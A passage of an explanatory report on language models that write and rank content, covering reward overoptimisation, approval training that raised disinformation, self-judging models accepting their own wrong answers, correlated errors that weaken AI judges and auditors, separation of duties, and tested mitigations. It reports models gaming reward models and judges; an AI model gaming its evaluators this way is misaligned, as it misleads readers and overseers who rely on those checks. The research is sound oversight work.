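Meta has done something similar with real advertising. Its Text Generation tool suggests variations on an advertiser's own wording, and the advertiser chooses which to run. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of AdLlama, the version of Llama 2 behind the tool. Training started with about 7 million pairs of ads that were identical except for the main text. A reward model learned to predict which ad in each pair had the higher click-through rate,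 the share of views that lead to a click. AdLlama then learned to write text that this reward model scored highly.

In a ten-week trial in early 2024, about 35,000 US advertisers received either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate well-written ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The published standard error implies a wide 95% confidence interval for this increase, from just under 1% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations.

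The deployed model therefore did improve what it was trained to improve, but only because the team went back to an earlier version of the writer. As training went on, the reward model's score kept rising while the text began to turn irrelevant or repetitive, which Jiang and colleagues attributed to overoptimisation. They chose the earlier version with the help of a second reward model and a small number of human ratings. The reward model used in training picked the better ad in only about 57% of unseen pairs, which left plenty of room for a writer to raise its score without earning more clicks.

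Jiang and colleagues use clicks as a substitute for purchases, which they say advertisers really want but are too rare to train on easily. The trial did not report whether AdLlama's ads were more or less accurate, or what the people who clicked thought of them. It also covered only a single round of training, because the training data came from ads that people had written. As a next step, Jiang and colleagues suggest training the next version on clicks for AdLlama's own text, which would create a feedback loop.

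*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examined accuracy directly. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote sales pitches for products, campaign messages for real political candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different biographies, each choosing between two versions of every message. The writers then trained on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also learned to predict the audience's comments. The writers had instructions to stay truthful.

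GPT-4o checked the messages for problems before and after training. The table gives the share it flagged in the text-feedback variant.

| Problem | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media: encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
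| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten figures rose. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter. On the same task, Qwen's disinformation rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, which is the study's best-known result. Some of the other changes are too small to mean much. Qwen's misleading sales pitches went from about 9 to 13, and training hardly made its pitches more popular, so this case doesn't show honesty being traded for popularity.

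The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts rather than with biographies, populism still rose by an average of 19% and misrepresentation by 18%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. These results suggest that training on approval can make a writer less truthful, and that the size of the effect depends on the writer, the task and who is approving.

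The gain in appeal carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). A ranker from an unrelated family can therefore teach a writer techniques that also work on human readers. The audience (GPT-4o-mini) and the checker (GPT-4o), however, were both OpenAI models. If GPT-4o tends to miss the same problems as GPT-4o-mini, it may have overlooked some of the claims that persuaded the audience, although people who reviewed 100 of its verdicts mostly agreed with them.

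### When the target itself is wrong

A ranker can predict its target perfectly and still promote the wrong things. X's feed ranks posts by predicted engagement, on the assumption that people engage with what they want to see. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 715 American users, using feeds collected through a browser extension in September and October 2024.

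The users filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and concern for nature. A language model trained on human annotations then rated how strongly each post expressed those values. For each user, the researchers compared the order of their own values with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and with the values that made a post from those accounts more likely to appear in the "For You" feed.

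The values in posts from followed accounts correlated moderately with the users' own values, at +0.302 on average. The values that the ranking amplified had a correlation of −0.150 with the users' values (−0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans). In a replication, the correlation was −0.199 for Democrats and +0.037 for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues trace the mismatch to replies. The posts that people liked and reposted fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but the correlation for replies was close to neutral for Republicans (+0.056) and slightly negative for Democrats (−0.070). Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises the study as showing that users engage more with content they disagree with, which is true of replies at most. People often reply to argue, and X once gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight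 of a predicted like. If the ranker counts an angry reply as interest, it will show that person more similar posts.

This explanation is plausible but rests on little data. Replies made up 6.8% of the recorded engagement, or about 65 replies if that share refers to the 961 events analysed. The study was observational, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. X has also changed its ranker since 2024. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (404 Media, 2026) reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, told users the old emphasis on replies "is no longer true". According to Bier, X had recently boosted predicted replies to friends' posts fifteenfold, and this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. But in the weights that Antipov lists from X's August 2026 code release, a predicted reply still counts ten times as much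 as a predicted like.

An earlier study of the same platform, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, surveyed users and found that they only slightly preferred the tweets the engagement ranking chose to those in a chronological feed. They were less likely to prefer the political tweets the ranking chose.

None of this depends on who wrote the posts. Training a writing model to attract replies would reward provocation, whether the model was Grok, Claude or Llama. Switching to a ranker from another family would change nothing if it predicted the same engagement.

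### What a shared family could add

Exploitation might be worse when the writer and ranker come from the same model family. They may share blind spots, so that the ranker approves mistakes the writer makes even without being trained to please it. The writer may also find high-scoring text faster, because it already assigns a high probability to the kind of text the ranker favours. A writer with the ranker's own weights can also score its drafts privately before publication. But anyone with a copy of an openly released ranker can do the same, so access to the ranker may matter more than belonging to its family.

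In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested the extreme case, in which the writer and the judge are the same model. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems four times each, judged its answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained on pairs of an answer it had accepted and one it had rejected. The required format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate, so the self-judging caused the earlier rise.

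The gap between the acceptance rate and the true accuracy cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. This limits the damage when the writer is capable. When the models could reason normally and got 76% to 88% of problems right, the gap was only 9 to 13 points.

Zhou then had other judges score the writer's wrong answers from before and after training. If the writer had learned to exploit weaknesses specific to its own family, its answers should have fooled related judges more than unrelated ones.

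| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | Rise in points | Rise as a share of the room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the writer itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 25.5 | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 24.8 | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 19.7 | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 15.4 | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 8.8 | 17% |

The three Qwen judges' rates of accepting wrong answers rose the most in percentage points. But Gemma already accepted three quarters of the wrong answers before the training, so its rate couldn't rise much. As a share of the room left, Gemma's rise was larger than that of either of the bigger Qwen models. Only Llama held up well, possibly because it was a stricter judge. When Llama was both writer and judge, it accepted 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, and the training inflated its scores less than it had Qwen's.

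Zhou also trained the Qwen writer against the Llama judge. The gap between acceptance and accuracy ended at 40 points, compared with 53 to 64 points when Qwen3 models of various sizes judged themselves. This is the best sign so far that an unrelated ranker is harder to exploit, although much of the difference existed before training. Zhou's figures imply a starting gap of about 33 points for the Llama judge, against 51 for Qwen3-4B. Results varied by chance when Gemma was both writer and judge, with its scores inflating in three of five repetitions.

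Selection alone was enough to produce the effect, without training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged its own work. With one program per problem, its acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share that worked. When it could choose from all 16, the gap was 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. A feed that shows only the few highest-scoring posts out of many applies the same kind of selection pressure, even if no writer learns from the result.

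What a writer learns from a judge also depends on how general the lesson is. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using a judge's verdict as the reward. When the judge wrongly accepted a particular false answer, the writer learned to give that answer to that question, but almost nothing carried over to new questions. The form of an answer did carry over, and in all eight runs where the judge rewarded length, the writer also gave longer answers to new questions.

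A judge's tendency to reject correct answers in a whole category spreads to the writer just as easily. Across the 750 training questions, a Qwen3.5 judge at its strictest setting rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the Llama writer refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before, none of which had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name, so training had not erased the knowledge. Overall accuracy and the share of refusals were about the same as with an equally strict grader that rejected answers at random, so an operator watching those two numbers would have missed the loss.

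Sharing a model family with the judge made no visible difference here. Under the Qwen judge, the Qwen writer lost 82% of the former capitals it had known, and the Llama writer lost more. Llama also lost more under judges from other companies, which suggests that the gap comes from the writers rather than their relationship with the judge. When five judges from five developers decided by majority vote, the writers still lost 85% and 95% of these answers, because the judges treated the same ones as doubtful.

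## Separation of duties: what would make a ranker independent

The five judges on that panel came from five companies, yet they rated the same correct answers as doubtful. An operator who uses a ranker from another company therefore may not get an independent judgment.

Separation of duties is the rule that whoever produces something must not also approve it. Accountants relied on it long before computers. David Clark and David Wilson described it for computer systems in a 1987 paper on commercial security, using a company purchase as their example. One employee authorises the order, a second records the delivery, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorises the payment. An employee who wants to pay a fake supplier then needs help from colleagues. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder had set out a related principle in 1975, which they credited to Roger Needham. A lock that needs two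 keys is safer than one that needs a single key, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it.

NIST, the US standards agency, lists separation of duties as AC-5 in its catalogue of security controls. Organisations must identify the duties that need separating and set up system access to match. For example, the staff who administer access controls should not also administer the audits. NIST says the purpose is to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion".

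### From people who cheat to models that err alike

That wording assumes a dishonest person. A clerk who wants to steal has to persuade a second clerk, who may refuse or report the attempt. When two models share a blind spot, the ranker approves the writer's mistake without any collusion, because it would have made the same one.

Some of the usual refinements to separation of duties also fail when the ranker shares the writer's blind spots. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing staff at random for each operation, so that conspirators can't know who will check them and would succeed only by luck. A random draw doesn't help if every ranker in the pool has the same blind spot as the writer. AC-5 allows organisations to divide work among different "individuals or roles". One language model can fill both roles under two prompts, which satisfies the wording but provides only one set of opinions.

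Separation of duties can limit the misuse of power in AI ranking much as it does in an accounts department. A company that controls both models can promote its own model's text with a hand-written rule, and a team that can see the ranker's scores can train its writing model to raise them. Separate owners and restricted access to the scores make both harder. Separation also protects against accidental errors, but only if the two models' errors are unrelated.

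### Four kinds of separation

| What is separate | What this removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | One company's power to promote its own model's text | Both companies may run the same model |
| Weights | Identical probabilities for every text | Both models may come from one base model |
| Training data | Mistakes and habits learned from the same documents | Some items are hard for any model |
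| Errors | Any extra tendency to miss this writer's mistakes | The ranker's ordinary mistakes |

A ranker provides an independent check on the model that wrote the content only if the two make different errors. Separate owners, weights and data are worth having partly because they make this more likely, but none of them guarantees it. Two rival companies could still build models that fail on the same items. Separate ownership isn't strictly necessary either, since one company could in principle build two models whose errors hardly overlap.

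Suppose a writer errs on 10% of items and the ranker's job is to catch those errors. The share of all items that get through with an error is

writer's error rate × share of that writer's errors that the ranker misses

If 10% of the writer's items contain an error and an independent ranker misses one in ten of those, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of all items are flawed and get through. With a ranker that is not independent and misses six in ten, the figure is 6%.

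An ordinary accuracy test could hide the difference. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of errors from twenty writers, and the second ranker misses 60% of the errors by the writer from its own model family and 10% of everyone else's. Its overall miss rate is 12.5%, which looks nearly as good as the independent ranker's 10%. The operator therefore has to test the ranker on errors by the writer it will check.

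### Programs that people wrote separately

Engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the versions vote on each output. If one version has a bug, the others should outvote it. The method depends on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each one on a million test cases. They found that the individual programs were extremely reliable, but that two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict.

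If each of the 27 programs independently failed on, say, one input in 10,000, any given pair would fail together on one input in 100 million. With 351 possible pairs, a million tests should produce only three or four joint failures.

People can work apart and still fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two unrelated models each err on 2.5% of easy items and 40% of hard ones, and a fifth of the items are hard. Each model then errs on 10% of items overall. Within each group their errors are independent, but across all items they err together on

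0.8 × 0.025² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 3.25%

and not on the 1% that multiplying 10% by 10% would give. In general, if two models face the same pattern of difficulty, the share of items on which both err is the square of their average error rate plus the variance of that rate across items. Applied to the earlier example, this means that replacing a related ranker with an unrelated one might cut the errors that get through from 6% to about 3%. Getting down to 1% would take a ranker that finds different things hard.

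The experiment set off a long dispute. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers complained of inaccurate statements about their work and stressed that they had examined only one aspect of the method, whether failures were statistically independent. They had not shown that extra versions are useless. As a University of Washington lecture slide puts it, separate versions may bring an additive benefit but not a multiplicative one.

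Independence may also be impractical to prove where it matters most. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, written by Butler and Finelli for NASA, argues that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Operators of feeds and search engines can test independence more easily, because language models make mistakes often enough for operators to count the shared ones.

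### Language models from different makers

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a way of counting them. Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Their measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

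A CAPA of 0 means that two models agree as much as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means complete agreement. Suppose each model is right on 70% of questions with four options. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 for the right answers plus 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 for matching wrong ones, or 52%. If the models agree on 64% of questions, their CAPA is 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also captures near misses.

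The researchers gave 39 models 8,707 hard questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, each in multiple-choice and free-text form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that correlation reflects ability, since a weak model will resemble a strong judge less and also deserve lower marks. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, but all remained statistically significant. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the answers by its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time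 and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human interviewers to favour candidates like themselves. The name suggests a preference for similar models, but the judges may simply have passed answers containing mistakes they would also make, the alternative that Roytburg and colleagues checked for in self-preference. The distinction matters much less to an operator who wants errors caught, because a shared mistake reaches readers either way. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their study is correlational, and nobody yet has a good way to make a model less similar to a judge without also making it less capable.

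The similarity extends across companies. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 openly available models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggested that using a different network architecture might not be enough to avoid it.

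*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with a simpler measure. It counts how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The overlap was substantial on two large public leaderboards, and it was higher for more accurate models. With four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Some of the agreement above that rate could occur even without common training, because some wrong options would fool most readers.

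This overlap is not yet the figure an operator needs. If a ranker checks an answer by comparing it with the one it would have given,

share of errors missed = share of the writer's errors on which the ranker is also wrong × share of those on which both give the same wrong answer

If a ranker gets half of the writer's missed questions wrong too, and gives the same wrong answer as the writer in 60% of those cases, it misses 30% of the writer's errors. If it gave the same wrong answer in only a third of those cases, it would miss 17%. A model that often fails on the same questions as the writer can therefore still be a useful check if its wrong answers are different. This calculation works well for facts and sums, but poorly for judgments of style or persuasiveness.

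Shared errors also reduce what one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, across 12 model pairs and 15 tasks. The larger model gained more on tasks where the two models' errors were less similar. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the gap in accuracy. Part of the gain came from knowledge in the smaller model that the larger one lacked, which a near-copy could not have supplied.

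### Preference leakage

Two models can also be related without sharing a brand. Developers often use one company's model to write training examples for another company's model. If the first model later judges the second, it may favour answers that bear traces of its own writing. *Preference Leakage* (2025) names and tests this problem. It distinguishes three cases: the judge is the same model that generated the training data, one of the two inherits from the other, or both belong to one family.

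Suppose a small company trains a writing assistant on a million texts by GPT and sells it under its own name. A website that uses the assistant wants an independent check, so it adds a GPT ranker. The assistant learned what a good article looks like from GPT's text, and the ranker may apply much the same standards. This can happen even though the two products have different owners and different weights, and don't count as one model family under this report's definition.

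*Preference Leakage* reports that judges favoured models trained on data from a source related to the judge, across several models and benchmarks. It describes this bias as harder to detect than those identified earlier. Because the link runs through the training data, a buyer who compares brand names will miss it.

Leakage could also explain part of the similarity between different companies' models. Goel and colleagues left out pairs from the same developer partly to avoid counting models trained on one another's output, but this doesn't exclude pairs in which one company's model was trained on a rival's text. If many developers trained their models on output from the same few leading models, the models' errors would become more similar even without direct contact between the companies. Researchers can't separate this effect from that of training on the same web pages using the public data.

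### What the law separates

The closest legal rule, Article 6(5) of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), applies to companies known as gatekeepers, the large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. A gatekeeper must not treat its own services and products "more favourably, in ranking and related indexing and crawling" than similar ones from third parties, and it must rank under transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, points out that the ban is narrow because it covers only ranking, indexing and crawling. But under Recital 52, ranking includes every form of relative prominence, even a voice answer or a page that presents a single result, so an AI answer that recommends one hotel could count as a ranking.

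On 23 July 2026, the European Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking this rule in its search engine, part of a total of €890 million in fines (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The Commission's decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), lists the favoured services, which include shopping comparison, flights, hotels, maps, translation, sports results and games.

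The Commission applied three conditions, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*: Google offers a service that is distinct from search and appears among or beside the results, third parties offer similar services that Google also ranks, and Google treats its own better. A unit counts as distinct if people can do something on the page other than search the web, such as compare offers and start a purchase, or play solitaire, or if Google fills it from a pre-selected source. The sports panel qualified partly because it relied mainly on licensed data, and the games because Google had coded them itself.

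Rijo notes that the finding does not cover AI Overviews, the summaries Google's models write above the search results. It is not obvious how the conditions would apply to them, because a summary looks like Google's own product but draws its material from pages across the web, as ordinary search results do. The Commission has so far only taken note of Google's proposals for applying the decision's principles to AI Overviews and to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, and discussions continue. A separate EU antitrust investigation, described in Digital Watch's *Google faces renewed EU scrutiny over AI competition*, is examining whether Google gives its own AI services preferential placement and how it uses publishers' content in AI summaries.

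Britain has gone further with the Competition and Markets Authority's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, dated 17 June 2026, which names AI Overviews and AI Mode. From 17 December 2026, Google must apply the same objective criteria to its own products and to equivalent ones from third parties. This rule covers the order of search results inside AI features and the position of ordinary results relative to those features. Google may depart from this rule for up to six months for a new feature while it finds out where the feature belongs.

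Neither rule would clearly prohibit a ranking model from favouring text written by its own family. Suppose Google's ranker used a Gemini model that favoured articles written with Gemini. The articles would belong to thousands of independent publishers, so Google would not be promoting its own service, and it would be applying the same criteria to everybody. A publisher could argue that favouring one model's phrasing is not an "objective" criterion. During the consultation described in the Competition and Markets Authority's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), a few respondents asked the regulator to tie that word to standards that outsiders could verify. The regulator decided that the word's plain meaning was clear enough.

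The laws also cover cases that don't involve model families. A fixed rule that puts Google's flight search at the top can break the European ban without any language model. Both laws regulate how a company behaves, letting it keep both roles if it treats others equally, so they don't settle whether someone else should run the ranker.

### The case for combining the roles

Using separate models to write and rank content adds expense and work. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post on software research, puts the cost of N independent versions of a program at around N times the cost of one, though language models have made each version much cheaper. A second ranking model also adds running costs and needs its own security checks and updates. *Preference Leakage* acknowledges that using language models both to generate data and to judge makes training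 and evaluation considerably more efficient.

Using a single model may also make judgments more consistent. If an operator forbids medical advice, a writer and ranker with the same weights will probably interpret the rule similarly, so fewer drafts will fail over disagreements about what it covers. But if both misread the rule in the same way, the ranker will not catch the writer's mistake.

Google makes a related argument at the company level. *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Google introduced its changes to European search, it warned that they made results worse. Treating rivals equally may well make search somewhat less convenient for users, but every figure behind the warning came from Google. The dispute also concerns the placement of services, so it is weak evidence on whether one model should both write and rank.

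The best argument for combining the roles is that the strongest available judge may belong to the same model family as the writer. Goel and colleagues estimated how much a judge's scores depended on a model's true accuracy and how much on its similarity to the judge. The table gives their regression coefficients, which are best compared across judges by reading down each column.

| Judge | Effect of similarity | Effect of true accuracy |
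|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.47 | 1.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.15 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.61 | 0.92 |

The larger judges tracked accuracy much more closely. Similarity still affected their scores, but less than it did for the smallest judge in each family. An operator who replaced a large related judge with a small unrelated one could easily get worse rankings.

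Suppose a strong ranker from the writer's family misses 30% of the writer's errors and wrongly rejects 2% of its good items. A weaker, unrelated ranker misses 20% of the errors but rejects 15% of the good items. If the writer errs on 10% of items, then out of all items, the related ranker lets through 3% that contain errors and rejects 1.8% that are good. The unrelated ranker lets through 2% and rejects 13.5%. Most operators would sensibly choose the related ranker for film recommendations, but they might not for medical advice.

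This argument is weaker when several companies have models of similar strength, because the operator can then use an unrelated ranker without giving up much ability. It is strongest in specialised fields where one developer is well ahead. If models from different companies keep making more similar errors as they improve, switching to another company's ranker will help less, and there will be less reason to pay for a second model.

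The calculation also covers only errors, which is enough when one model writes everything the ranker sees. If a company's assistant produces ten drafts and a related model picks one, a preference for the family's style can't disadvantage another writer, because the assistant wrote every draft. The main risk is shared blind spots. On an open platform, the ranker's preferences also determine whose writing gets seen, so a related ranker could catch more errors than any alternative and still be unfair to everyone who writes without that family's model.

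## Which safeguards have been tested, and what each one fixes

An operator who keeps a ranker related to the writer can still try to correct it. Researchers have tested several corrections, mostly for self-preference in judges that compare two texts. A correction that weakens self-preference may not reduce the general preference for AI text or fix errors that the writer and ranker share.

### Telling the judge to ignore the author

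The simplest remedy is an extra instruction in the prompt. In the résumé study, Xu and colleagues told judges not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written a résumé, and to focus only on its content. They also tried adding two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and taking a majority vote. The table shows the gap, in percentage points and adjusted for quality, between how often a judge picked its own summary and how often it picked the human one.

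| Judge | No remedy | With the instruction | With two extra voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The instruction cut the bias by 62% for Llama, but by only 26% for GPT-4o and 17% for DeepSeek. A remaining gap of 60 points means the judge still picks its own summary 80% of the time. Nobody told these judges who wrote each summary, so they may have mistaken familiar wording for quality, which an instruction to focus on quality would not correct. The test also covered only comparisons with human text.

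### Adding more voters

The vote did better, cutting the bias by 60% to 71%. (The study's summary gives 17% to 63% as the range for both remedies, which leaves out its own 71% for Llama.) But much of this reduction would occur even if the extra voters never read the résumés. Suppose the original judge picks its own summary with probability *p* and the other two voters toss coins. The judge gets its way unless both coins go against it, so

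chance that its own summary wins = ¾*p* + ¼(1 − *p*) = ¼ + ½*p*

This halves the gap if the two small models agree on half the pairs, as they would by choosing at random. If they agree more often, perhaps because both tend to pick whichever summary comes first, the gap shrinks further. For example, if they agree on 65% of pairs without favouring either writer, the original judge decides only the other 35%, and the gap falls by 65%.

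Random votes reduce accuracy as much as they reduce bias. If one judge picks the better text 80% of the time and two others vote at random, the majority will pick the better text only 65% of the time. Xu and colleagues report the change in bias but not in accuracy, so the small models may have contributed little except noise. The result also doesn't show that mixing model families helps, because the bias fell most for Llama 3.3, where all three voters were Llama models.

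### Disguising the author

If judges favour familiar wording, changing the wording should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each model chose an option and gave a short reason, and a judge then compared its own answer with another model's. The important cases were those where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

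Judges chose the correct answer more often after a separate model replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. For four judges with published figures, the share of correct verdicts in these cases rose by 3 to 7 percentage points, for example from 28.8% to 32.2% for Kimi K2. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and altered answers. The same changes affected verdicts much less when a judge compared two other models' answers.

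However, most of the wrong verdicts remained. When Mahbub and Feng also counted cases where the judge's own answer was right, accuracy improved for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3, one of the judges that most often stuck to their own wrong answers.

The researchers then had each judge paraphrase the other model's answer so that both answers would read like the judge's own writing. They expected the bias to shrink further, but it grew. With the differences in style gone, the judges apparently chose the answer they agreed with. Disguising the author can therefore reduce a preference for familiar wording, but it can't correct a false belief that the writer and ranker share.

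Some of these judges may have had no self-preference to remove. Roytburg and colleagues retested three of them on the same questions, with other models' wrong answers as the baseline. Llama 4 Scout supported its own wrong answers 6.5 points more than the baseline, but Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B supported theirs 6.5 and 7.6 points less. If synonyms made the last two more accurate, they probably did so for another reason, such as by making a wrong answer slightly less convincing.

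A platform usually doesn't know which posts a related model wrote, so it would have to alter a copy of every post before ranking. Mahbub and Feng altered only one answer in each pair, so their results don't show what happens when both are altered.

*Breaking the Mirror* proposes reducing the judge's bias towards its own answers by shifting its internal activations while it compares texts. According to Mahbub and Feng, this kind of steering also reversed about half of the verdicts in which the judge had correctly preferred its own answer, which is a serious drawback.

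### Auditors from another family

*Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second model can correct the first. Qwen2.5-72B answered factual questions whose prompts contained a misleading cue, then an auditor model read its reasoning and gave the final answer. The cues were a majority opinion (bandwagon), an expert's endorsement (authority), an irrelevant remark (distraction) or the user's own guess (sycophancy). The table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct. Each figure is based on 200 questions, and the averages were calculated from the study's results.

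| Set-up | Bandwagon | Authority | Distraction | Sycophancy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B alone | 83.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 | 77.6 |
| Qwen 7B, then Qwen 72B | 83.5 | 74.0 | 92.7 | 72.5 | 80.7 |
| Qwen 72B, then GPT-4o | 88.7 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 64.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen 72B, then GLM-5 | 57.5 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 89.0 | 77.8 |
| Qwen 72B, then MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 90.5 | 82.5 | 76.9 |
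| Qwen 72B, then DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5 | 58.5 | 79.0 | 69.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen 72B, then Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 60.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that same-family auditing recovers only part of the loss and that the auditor should come from another family. The authority column supports this, with a gain of 7.5 points for the Qwen pair compared with 16.3 for GPT-4o. But on average the Qwen pair beat four of the five outside auditors, so the averages don't support it as a general rule. The comparison is also uneven because the Qwen pair started from a much smaller model's answer and ended with Qwen 72B, so no other Qwen model audited Qwen 72B.

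A poorly chosen auditor was worse than none. Kimi-K2.5 got 87.5% of the bandwagon questions right alone, but only 40% after reading Qwen's reasoning, far worse than either model by itself. It also behaved least like the other models on a small set of test prompts, while GPT-4o was about as similar to Qwen 72B as a model from the same family. Behaving differently from the first model was therefore not enough to make a model a good auditor.

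The best auditor also depended on the cue. GPT-4o was strongest on the first three and GLM-5 on sycophancy. Wang and colleagues used half of the questions to choose an auditor for each cue and the other half to test the choice. Accuracy was 88.4% with this method, 82.4% with GPT-4o auditing every question, and 80.5% with no auditor. Without data on how well each auditor had corrected Qwen, their formula selected Kimi every time, and accuracy fell to 66%. The method also requires the operator to know which kind of cue each question contains.

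None of these cues involves authorship, so the study doesn't test whether an outside auditor corrects self-preference or family preference. But it shows that an operator needs to test an auditor on the mistakes of the model it will check.

### Rotating the judges

Using several judges avoids relying on any one of them, but having five judges score every text takes five times as many evaluations as using one. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, instead assign judges to texts in turn. They assume that each judge scores a given writer above or below the panel's average by a fixed amount. These offsets add up to zero across the panel, so they cancel if every judge scores the same number of the writer's texts.

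In the test, five models answered the 80 questions of the MT-Bench benchmark and also judged the answers. With five judge calls per question, a single randomly chosen judge disagreed with the full panel about which model ranked first in 51% of trials. This rate fell to 33% when a judge was picked at random for each answer, 27% when all five judges were used on each answer, and 20% with rotation. The top two models were only about 0.03 points apart on a ten-point scale, so many of these disagreements were probably just swaps between two nearly equal models.

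Rotation reproduces the panel's average, including any bias that all its members share. If every judge overrates AI text, the average score for AI text will also be too high. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

Averaging also leaves part of each family's preference for its own texts in place. Suppose a panel has one judge from each of four families, and each judge gives its own family 6.7 extra points. Each family's texts then gain about 1.7 points in the panel's average score. These gains cancel when two of the four families compete, but not when one competes with a human writer or a model from a fifth family. In *Who Judges Matters*, removing one family from an otherwise balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of the results.

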